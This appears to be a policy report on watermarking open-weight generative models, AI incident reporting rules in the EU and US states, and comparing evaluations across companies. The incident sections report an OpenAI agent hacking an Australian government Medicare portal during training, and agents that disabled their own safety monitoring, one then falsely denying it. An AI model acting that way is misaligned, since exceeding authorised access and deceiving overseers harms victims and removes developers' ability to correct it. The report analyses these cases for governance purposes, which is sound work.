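The joint check by Nemecek and colleagues works only if the picture carries a watermark, which the researchers had to add themselves. They used an open-weight image generator, so anyone can download its parameters (the weights) and run or alter the model. Someone else running the same model could have left the watermark out.

A company such as OpenAI runs its image generator on its own servers, so every picture passes through its marking software before a customer sees it. With an open-weight model, users run all the software themselves. Meta's *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the original Stable Diffusion, whose watermark was an extra step that users could leave out. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that users can leave out text watermarks too, because these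 usually act on the choice of each word, and whoever downloads the weights also picks the software that makes the choice. *The Stable Signature* cites an estimate that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories.

### Marks trained into the weights

A model maker can instead train the mark into the model, so that ordinary use produces marked output without an extra step. Fernandez and colleagues did this for image generators in which a main network produces a compressed description of the picture and a decoder turns it into pixels.

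The researchers trained a detector to read a 48-bit message from a picture. They then adjusted the generator's decoder until every picture it produced contained one chosen message, which took about a minute on a single graphics processor. If the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin flips, fewer than one such picture in a billion will match the chosen message in 44 or more of the 48 bits. At a false-positive rate of one in a billion, the detector found 99% of marked pictures when they were unedited and 84% when they were cropped to a tenth of their area.

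Users often fine-tune open models, which means training them further on new examples, for instance to teach a model to draw the user's own dog. According to Meta, the popular fine-tuning methods in 2023 changed the main network but not the decoder, so the mark survived. Meta also acknowledged that the marking method didn't suit generators without this kind of decoder.

By January 2026, Meta's researchers could put the mark in either the main network or the decoder. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector could read a 64-bit message after ordinary edits to the picture, such as cropping and compression. In one generator, the detector read about 95% of the bits correctly when the mark was in the main network and about 97% when it was in the decoder.

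Fine-tuning two marked models on 50 unmarked pictures weakened the mark in the main network. After gentle fine-tuning, the detector read 82% of the bits correctly for one model and 76% for the other. After more aggressive fine-tuning, it read 70% and 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

To keep false positives below one in 1,000, a detector would need at least 45 of 64 bits to match. If errors are independent, it would still catch about 99% of marked pictures when it reads 82% of the bits correctly, but fewer than a quarter when it reads 65%. So a mark can survive light customisation but be lost in heavier use. Both models were built for research and draw objects from a fixed list of categories, so popular generators may behave differently.

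For text, the mark has to change which words the model tends to produce. Xue and colleagues train the model and its detector together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model has learned. The detector found 92% of marked passages at a 1% false-positive rate. Even at a looser 5% rate, it found only 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier methods found 48% and 23%. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a mark trained into the model that is almost as easy to detect as one added during generation.

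*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports the best recent result for text. The method changes only the model's last layer, which gives each possible next word a score. A secret key defines several lists of favoured words. The altered layer selects a list according to the meaning of the preceding text and raises the scores of the words on it. Because the selection depends on meaning, a paraphrase tends to lead to the same list. The detector found at least 99% of marked 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate.

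Developers often fine-tune a released model to follow instructions, as a chatbot does. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned one of their marked models this way, the detector still identified every news-style passage but only about 70% of answers to instructions. The lower figure matters more because people mostly use chatbots for such answers.

OpenStamp's detector would also be hard to connect to others. It compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original, unmarked one. The maker therefore has to keep the original weights secret, which rules out the method for models whose unmarked weights are already public. Each test also requires running the model, so checking an article against 20 open models would take 20 runs. The typical score of unmarked text depends on its source, so the detector has no single false-positive rate. An operator who combined 20 such detectors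 could not calculate the overall error rate as simply as in the earlier examples.

### What the EU asks of open-model makers

Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot or a picture app, not to the models inside them. Systems released under an open-source licence remain fully subject to the article, as the law firm William Fry notes. A company that builds a picture app on a free model must therefore mark the app's output. It can rely on a mark that the model's maker trained into the model, according to another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, but it remains responsible for complying with the Act.

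A model's maker has no such duty if it publishes only the weights. Bontcheva and colleagues' code encourages signatories that make models to build in a watermark and supply a detector before release, but requires neither.

The code also relaxes two rules that open-source developers would find hard to follow. Signatories normally have to prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source systems and models a note in the documentation is enough, because a prohibition could conflict with the freedoms the licence grants. Signatories must also protect the private keys that sign their metadata, except when the software runs where the keys can't be protected, such as on the user's own computer. If the key came with the software, the user could sign any record with it.

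The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, even when someone makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. If a hobbyist made the newspaper editor's picture of the flooded airport with an open model that adds no mark, it could reach the public without anyone breaking Article 50.

Two of the code's signatories, Black Forest Labs and Mistral, publish open-weight models. The code covers what their own services generate, but they can still publish weights without a mark trained into them. The European Commission's list of signatories does not show what the two companies have done since signing.

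Information on how many other companies mark their output is incomplete. In July 2025, more than a year before the EU duty took effect, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies. It found no text or image watermarks at xAI, or at DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that publish open-weight models. The comparison doesn't show what share of open image generators mark their pictures. Segmind, which offers access to many companies' models, said that marking output at its own gateway was a priority but that it had not yet released the feature. It advised customers to check each model they use for signed metadata and watermarks.

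### What "no mark found" tells an editor

Suppose the editor runs every available detector on the airport picture and finds nothing. To see what that result is worth, take 1,000 pictures, of which 400 are AI-made. If 60% of the AI-made pictures carry a mark, that is 240, and detectors that find 90% of marks will catch 216 of them. The other 184 AI-made pictures end up in the same pile as the 600 genuine ones. The chance that a picture from this pile is AI-made is

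184 / (184 + 600) ≈ 0.23.

Finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 40% to about 23%. If 95% of the AI-made pictures carried a mark, only 58 would escape detection. They would be 58 of the 658 pictures with no detected mark, so the chance would fall to about 9%.

Finding no mark multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by 1 − md, where m is the share of AI-made pictures that carry a mark and d is the share of marks that detectors find. The table uses the same 40% starting point and 90% detection rate. It leaves out false positives, which barely change the results if their combined rate is 1%.

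| AI-made pictures that carry a mark | Odds multiplied by | Chance that a picture with no mark found is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 38% |
| 60% | 0.46 | 23% |
| 95% | 0.145 | 9% |
| All | 0.10 | 6% |

These figures are too low for deceptive pictures, because people who want to deceive can choose tools that leave no mark. Suppose 380 of the 400 AI-made pictures are harmless and marked, and the other 20 are deceptive and unmarked. The overall marking rate is still 95%, and a picture in which the detectors find no mark still has a 9% chance of being AI-made. But the detectors catch 342 of the harmless pictures and none of the deceptive ones.

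The pictures the editor sees are also not a random sample, because someone who sends a newspaper a false picture of a disaster has more reason to avoid a mark than someone making a birthday card. If 40% of the pictures that reach the newsroom are AI-made and 10% of those carry a mark, finding no mark on a picture lowers the chance that it is AI-made only from 40% to about 38%.

Wider marking could help forgers. In *Stable Signature*, a post criticising Meta's method, the blogger Muffett warns that unmarked fakes will gain credibility if only bad actors can make them. The table supports this concern. As more ordinary AI pictures carry marks, people have better reason to trust unmarked pictures in general, and an unmarked fake benefits from that trust.

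### Proposals for content outside the scheme

One response is to require model makers to train marks into the weights they publish. Most people probably use a model more or less as they receive it, and one maker can mark the output of thousands of apps, though this wouldn't catch a determined forger. If such a duty raised the share of marked pictures from 60% to 80%, the chance that a picture with no mark found is AI-made would fall from 23% to 16%. The burden on makers can also be small. Stable Signature needed a minute of computing, and Bakshi and colleagues measured no meaningful loss of ability on three standard tests.

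The maker has to keep a detector running for as long as the content circulates. A trained-in mark normally carries the same message in every copy of the model, so it can show which model made the airport picture, but not whether the picture came from a company's app or a hobbyist's computer. People could also keep using unmarked models they have already downloaded. A duty on makers would therefore be most effective for future models and casual users.

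Websites that distribute models could enforce such a duty more easily than a regulator. A model's maker may be anonymous or based outside the EU, but many users find models through a few large sites such as Hugging Face. A site could refuse to list an image generator unless it has a trained-in mark and a registered detector. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Hugging Face could act as a neutral party that stores verified information about models' watermarks. The proposal is mainly meant to settle disputes over who owns a model, but the editor's checking program could use a similar register to look up which detectors exist.

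People constantly publish fine-tuned and compressed versions of existing models, in many file formats. A hosting site that required a working mark would have to test each version, since a mark that worked in the original may be too weak in the copy. The site could automate this by generating a few hundred samples and running the registered detector on them, but it would need to decide how weak a mark to accept. Developers who disliked the rule could move to another site.

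Social networks can label AI-generated content when someone posts it. That would reach the private individuals whom the AI Act leaves out, and a network doesn't need to know where the model came from. But without a mark, it has to rely on the user's declaration or on forensic detection, as Chinese platforms already do. A forger has no reason to declare a fake, and forensic detection would wrongly flag some genuine photographs.

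Supporters of an exemption for open models can argue that all these duties fall on honest developers and miss the people who cause harm. A university group that publishes a model may have no revenue to pay for a detector. If it used OpenStamp, it would also have to withhold the original weights, which other researchers may want to study. Liu and colleagues doubt that mandates alone can work while users can run open models locally or turn to providers in unregulated countries. They prefer uses of watermarking that benefit its adopters, such as helping a developer keep its own model's output out of its training data. Muffett objects to compulsory marking on principle, calling it authoritarian.

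In the EU, companies that offer services built on open models still have to mark their output, which limits the harm of exempting the models' makers. But each company then has to do work that the maker could have done once, and content that private users make with the models carries no mark. The case for an exemption is also much stronger for a small research group than for a large company that publishes its weights.

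The last proposal avoids the problem of unwilling users by marking genuine content instead. Photographers and news agencies want others to believe their pictures, so they have a reason to sign them and keep the signed record attached. Fotoware's *EU AI Act Article 50 explained* points out that the signed records used to flag AI content can also authenticate genuine files. A forger who leaves out an AI watermark still can't produce a news agency's signature without the agency's key, though an editor who receives a signed picture has to trust the signer.

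Signatures on genuine pictures are most useful when an editor already expects them, for example from an agency that signs everything it sends. For other pictures, a missing signature means little until most cameras and phones add one. If 10% of the 600 genuine pictures in the earlier example had a signature and none of the AI-made ones did, 540 genuine and 400 AI-made pictures would remain unsigned. The chance that an unsigned picture is AI-made would be about 43%, only slightly above the original 40%. If nearly all cameras signed their pictures, a missing signature would be suspicious, even when a witness had an old phone or had removed the signature for fear of being identified.

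## Reporting AI incidents in a common form

Watermarks and signed records help people trace what an AI system produced. Governments also want to know when a system does harm, but companies often decide what to disclose, when, and to which office. A common format has to define what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it, what the report contains and who receives it. It should also let readers tell when two reports describe the same event. The EU and three American states have rules on most of these points, and a recent case in Australia shows how much the rules differ.

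### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch, explains that the model sent instructions through a public interface and made the server run them, without using a private account or password. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that this happened during internal training and evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

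OpenAI found the breach in mid-August. It was reviewing old training activity because its models had also hacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff read the email the next day, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

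The email came 84 days after the breach. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 15 August, that was 58 days after it happened and 26 days before the email.

### Which laws would have covered it

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Medicare breach doesn't clearly fit any of these.

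A voluntary code for such models, separate from the transparency code, sets out how to comply. In that code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks. That suggests its drafters wanted cases like this one reported. But the chapter gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a company could argue that a cyberattack with none of the four results is not a serious incident.

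The American laws set a much higher bar. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one of three specified ways;
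- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. The Medicare breach injured nobody, did far less than $1 billion in damage and did not involve stolen weights. The published accounts also don't describe the model deceiving OpenAI. The breach therefore probably would not have been reportable in any of the three states.

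The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines incidents more broadly. Its 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also covers hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. The breach would count at least as a hazard. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework lists 29 items a report can include, but it is voluntary and sets no legal deadline.

The table assumes that each set of rules covered the breach and that OpenAI discovered it on 15 August.

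| Rules | In force in August 2026? | Does the breach qualify? | Time to report | Latest date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes | Arguable | 5 days | 20 August | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | 15 days | 30 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | 18 August | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
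| Illinois SB 315 | No, from January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | 18 August | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | Yes, at least as a hazard | None | None | None specified |

Any of the four deadlines would have produced a report before 10 September. But the EU duty may not have applied, even if the breach was serious enough. It covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI could argue that a model still in internal training was not on the market, though the code's reporting commitment covers a model's entire life, including development. The general-purpose rules had applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

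None of the deadlines would have shortened the 58 days before discovery, because they all start when the company learns of the incident. A company that rarely checks its logs can therefore comply while reporting an incident long after it happened. New York makes it harder to put off a decision after discovery, because its 72 hours start once a company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if it hasn't formally concluded that one did.

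The laws also don't guarantee that the victim finds out. The EU code requires the report to identify the victim, but doesn't require the victim to receive it. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office can choose to pass them to "other governmental entities". Australia might therefore have had to wait for a regulator in Brussels or New York to decide to share the report.

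A deadline also doesn't guarantee that the recipient acts quickly. Services Australia took 12 days to contact OpenAI after the email arrived. It has also been slow to report its own data breaches. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them.

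### What a report contains

OpenAI explained its delay by saying that it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The EU code deals with this problem by splitting the report into stages. The first report covers seven items:

- the start and end dates;
- the harm and the victim;
- the chain of events;
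- the model;
- evidence of the model's involvement;
- the company's response;
- any action it recommends to the authorities.

If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so. It updates the report at least every four weeks and submits a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final version adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses.

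The three states require far less than the EU. Their reporting forms must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company may amend its report later but doesn't have to. An EU report contains everything needed to fill in a state form except the reasons and the answer about internal use. A state report doesn't contain enough to fill in an EU form, since it lacks a separate field for basic details such as the model's name.

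The Medicare breach would also be awkward to enter under a single date, because the model entered the portal in June, OpenAI noticed in August and the government found out in September. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for when an incident happened, when someone detected it, and when the company realised it had to report it. However, this template is for a different category of AI. The European Commission (2025) wants reporting for that category to align with the OECD framework where possible, but its guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models.

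### One event, several reports

Suppose an AI agent causes an incident in 2027 that meets every definition. Its developer would have to report to the AI Office, California, New York and two offices in Illinois. The three states will each publish yearly information about the incidents they have reviewed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the states must anonymise and aggregate this information, a researcher who added up their totals could count the incident three times and have no way to correct the error.

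Several incidents could also be counted as one, because the EU code lets a company include similar incidents in the report on the first. OpenAI's model reached four Australian government systems. One authority might record this as one incident and another as four.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, gives each event a number and files every report about the event under it. For example, incident 1228, a data breach involving ChatGPT and a government programme in New South Wales, has two reports. Regulators could link reports in the same way if the developer assigned each event an identifier and included it in every report. The high-risk template has a field for a reference number, but the receiving authority assigns it, so the same event would get a different number in each country.

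To reduce duplicate paperwork, each of the three states can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Only Illinois, which calls this section of its law "Interoperability", also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. New York still requires a copy of every federal report. None of these provisions covers reports to the EU.

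Without such agreements, the number of forms can grow quickly. In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies.

### Why a company might stay silent

A company that reports an incident pays for lawyers and may lose customers, while its rivals can learn from the report for free. This is another form of free-riding. After the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI apologised and promised money for Australia's cyber defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company's chief strategy officer had to answer questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October. Other developers could search their own training logs for similar break-ins without the same embarrassment.

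Some invented numbers show how a company might weigh the decision. Suppose reporting costs it $10 million. If it stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, it loses $30 million in business and pays a $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in New York and Illinois. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above

10 / (30 + 1) ≈ 0.32.

A fine of $3 million, the maximum for later violations, lowers this threshold only to about 30%. Halving the cost of reporting lowers it to 16%. In this example, protecting companies that report or finding better ways to discover hidden incidents would do more to encourage reporting than raising the fine. The calculation doesn't include the benefit to rivals, however large it is.

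The published timeline doesn't suggest that Services Australia had noticed the breach before OpenAI's email, so the chance of discovery may have been low. But much of the criticism was about the delay. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). A prompt report would probably have harmed OpenAI less than a late one, but perhaps still more than not reporting at all.

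In New York and Illinois, all developers of models above a certain computing threshold must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not reporting. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known developers above the same threshold in California's law, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. Companies don't always publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't easily tell who has to report.

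### What companies publish and share

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). These cases are useful evidence about how agents fail, but readers can't tell from the count whether OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than those of a company that has published two cases. That company may have safer agents, or it may search less carefully or define misbehaviour more narrowly.

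Four days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). These cases come much closer to meeting California's definition than the Medicare breach does, because they involve both deception and monitoring. But they are reportable only if the deception helped to undermine the monitoring and the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has to make that judgement first, and it said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence.

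Companies also share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement reduces free-riding because each member can expect something in return. But it doesn't give the public a record of incidents, and a government in Australia's position can't rely on it for a warning.

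In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta can still exchange warnings with the other companies through the Forum, but they haven't made the same promise to governments. The Paris Call sets no deadlines, so a company could send an alert 84 days after a breach and still claim to have kept its promise.

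### Confidentiality and legal protection

All three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* whether this will hold in practice. These protections are weaker than those in aviation, and neither stops a regulator or a victim from acting on what a report reveals.

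In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Partly in response, the US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and had it run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

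Pilots, controllers and others send NASA reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator will normally waive the penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA has received well over a million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is strong evidence that people will report when it is safe to do so, but weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved over the same period.

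Pilots have stronger incentives to report mistakes than AI companies do. A pilot's mistake is likely to be discovered, since radar may well have recorded it, and reporting it can save the pilot's licence. There are also enough pilots for anonymity to work. The EU code's drafters expected its rules for the most powerful models to cover only about five to 15 providers. If one of them reported anonymously that its agent had entered a Medicare portal, the others could probably guess which company it was. Confidential reporting may work better for individual employees, or for near misses that nobody outside the company has noticed.

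Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because companies do the reporting there too. When the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a ransomware group, it could compare Hive's victims with the reports it had received. Only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement. Estimates of under-reporting are rarely this good because investigators seldom have an independent list of incidents.

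Legal protection alone hasn't been enough to sustain information sharing. A 2015 law shields American companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of cyberattacks with the government. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of such signs shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the protection stayed in place. The drop was partly due to a major federal contributor that had stopped sharing.

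In 2022, Congress passed a law that will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The New York and Illinois AI laws set the same deadline but give companies less protection. Under the 2022 law, a victim can't sue a company merely for submitting a report, and regulators generally can't use the report to punish it. In its 2024 proposal for the detailed rules, the government estimated that they would cover about 316,000 organisations. With that many organisations reporting, officials can publish patterns without exposing any one company, which is much harder with a dozen AI developers.

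Aviation also treats accidents differently from near misses. Airlines must report accidents immediately, and investigators publish their findings, while the confidential system collects reports of mistakes that did no damage. The American AI laws exempt reports of even the worst incidents from public-records requests and don't require reports of most near misses. A developer whose agent enters a government server and does little damage, as OpenAI's did, can therefore leave the incident unreported without breaking any of the three state laws.

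## Making evaluations comparable across companies

Incident reports describe harm that has already happened. To compare models' risks beforehand, governments and customers rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. But two companies can run the same test and get scores that aren't properly comparable.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the model has to work out by playing. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the score. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, while Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra therefore looks 21 points better than Fable or almost nine points worse,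 depending on which Astra score the reader uses. These figures don't show how Fable would do on a setup adapted for Anthropic's models.

### What changes a score

A model's results depend partly on the software around it, often called a harness. The harness supplies the instructions, connects the model to tools such as a web browser, and controls what the model can keep in its notes. A harness that works well with one company's models may work badly with another's, so a standard setup isn't automatically fair.

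The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 30% of attempts. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the expected score is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

One company could report 30% and another 83% for equally capable models. A larger computing budget can also raise the score, because the model can reason for longer or check its work.

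Grading can also make results differ when the answers are free text, because many testers use a second model to grade them. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts. If the grader flags 90% of those answers but also 5% of the harmless ones, the reported rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. An equally safe chatbot would look much safer if it were tested with a more accurate grader.

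### Shared formats for tests and results

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect in 2024 as open-source software for running evaluations. Each evaluation combines a dataset of questions, a "solver" that contains the prompts and tools, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. Inspect logs the settings and the model's messages in a standard form. A tester can swap in another model and leave everything else unchanged, or compare two logs to find out why the scores differ. METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that publish comparisons of models, have used it. But two companies can still write different solvers for the same questions.

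MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It tests chatbots for harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and privacy. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts secret for official tests, publishes a similar number for practice, and grades every company's answers with the same set of models. The first results covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others.

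AILuminate's grades compare each system with a reference based on openly available models. If the reference gave 200 harmful answers to the 12,000 prompts, a system with fewer than 100 would be "Very Good", one with 100 to 300 "Good", one with up to 600 "Fair", and anything worse "Poor". A system is "Excellent" if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts, which here means fewer than 12. Because the grades are relative, a system's grade can change when MLCommons updates the reference, even if the system stays the same.

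The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation methods, standardises only how results are recorded. Its Every Eval Ever format, introduced in 2026, has fields for the model, the source of the score, the settings, and how to interpret the score, such as whether lower is better. Converters translate logs from Inspect and other testing tools into this format. Evaluators don't have to change their tests, but the format can't recover settings that a company never published.

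| Format | Questions | Prompts and tools | Grading | Record of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Tester chooses | Tester chooses | Tester chooses | Standard log |
| AILuminate | Same for everyone | Same for everyone | Same for everyone | Five grades |
| Every Eval Ever | Tester chooses | Tester chooses | Tester chooses | Standard file |

### Companies and governments as each other's testers

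An organisation that tests several companies' models can at least use the same prompts and grader for all of them. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its outer safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves.

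Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to get around their safety training. OpenAI warned that its automatic grader had made mistakes in those tests.

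OpenAI also asked the models factual questions without giving them web access. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of them, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which models did better depends on the scoring. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 8 wrong, while another answers 95 and gets 35 wrong. The first does better if the score counts errors (8 against 35), but the second does better if it counts correct answers (60 against 22).

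The exercise gave each company an expert outside view of its models and required few resources, and readers could compare models within each company's set of tests. But the two sets differed, and both companies knew their own models much better than their rival's. Participation was also voluntary, so a company that expected bad results could have declined.

Government institutes have run into similar difficulties. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tried. The British institute used different challenges, and o1 did worse than the best earlier model on the apprentice-level ones. Either result alone would mislead a reader about how consistently o1 outperformed earlier models.

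An international network of such institutes has tried to agree on methods by testing the same models together. In its first exercise, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises tested how safe two open-weight models were in ten languages, and whether AI agents would leak data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. In the language exercise, the institutes found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and that people still had to check the automatic graders' work. These exercises were mainly meant to improve methods, not to rank companies.

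Testers with deeper access may be unable to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but if another company redacted different evidence, outsiders would struggle to compare the two assessments.

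### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and then further training, which includes reinforcement learning and teaches them to solve problems and act as assistants. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log(p). Perplexity is

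e^(average loss per token).

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, publishes the company's figures and argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they wouldn't cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction of major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

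Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

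A company that acts alone can lose ground to its rivals, which kept OpenAI from watermarking text. A common limit addresses this problem. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But any company can stay out for now, and according to Constantin, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

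### Why perplexity depends on how text is split

Each developer uses a tokenizer, software that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text differently. If two companies test their models on the same 1,000-byte text, model A's tokenizer might split it into 250 tokens and model B's into 200. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts them to bits.

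| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Average loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Perplexity | e^2.0 ≈ 7.4 | e^2.4 ≈ 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Bits per byte | 500 / 0.693 / 1,000 ≈ 0.72 | 480 / 0.693 / 1,000 ≈ 0.69 |

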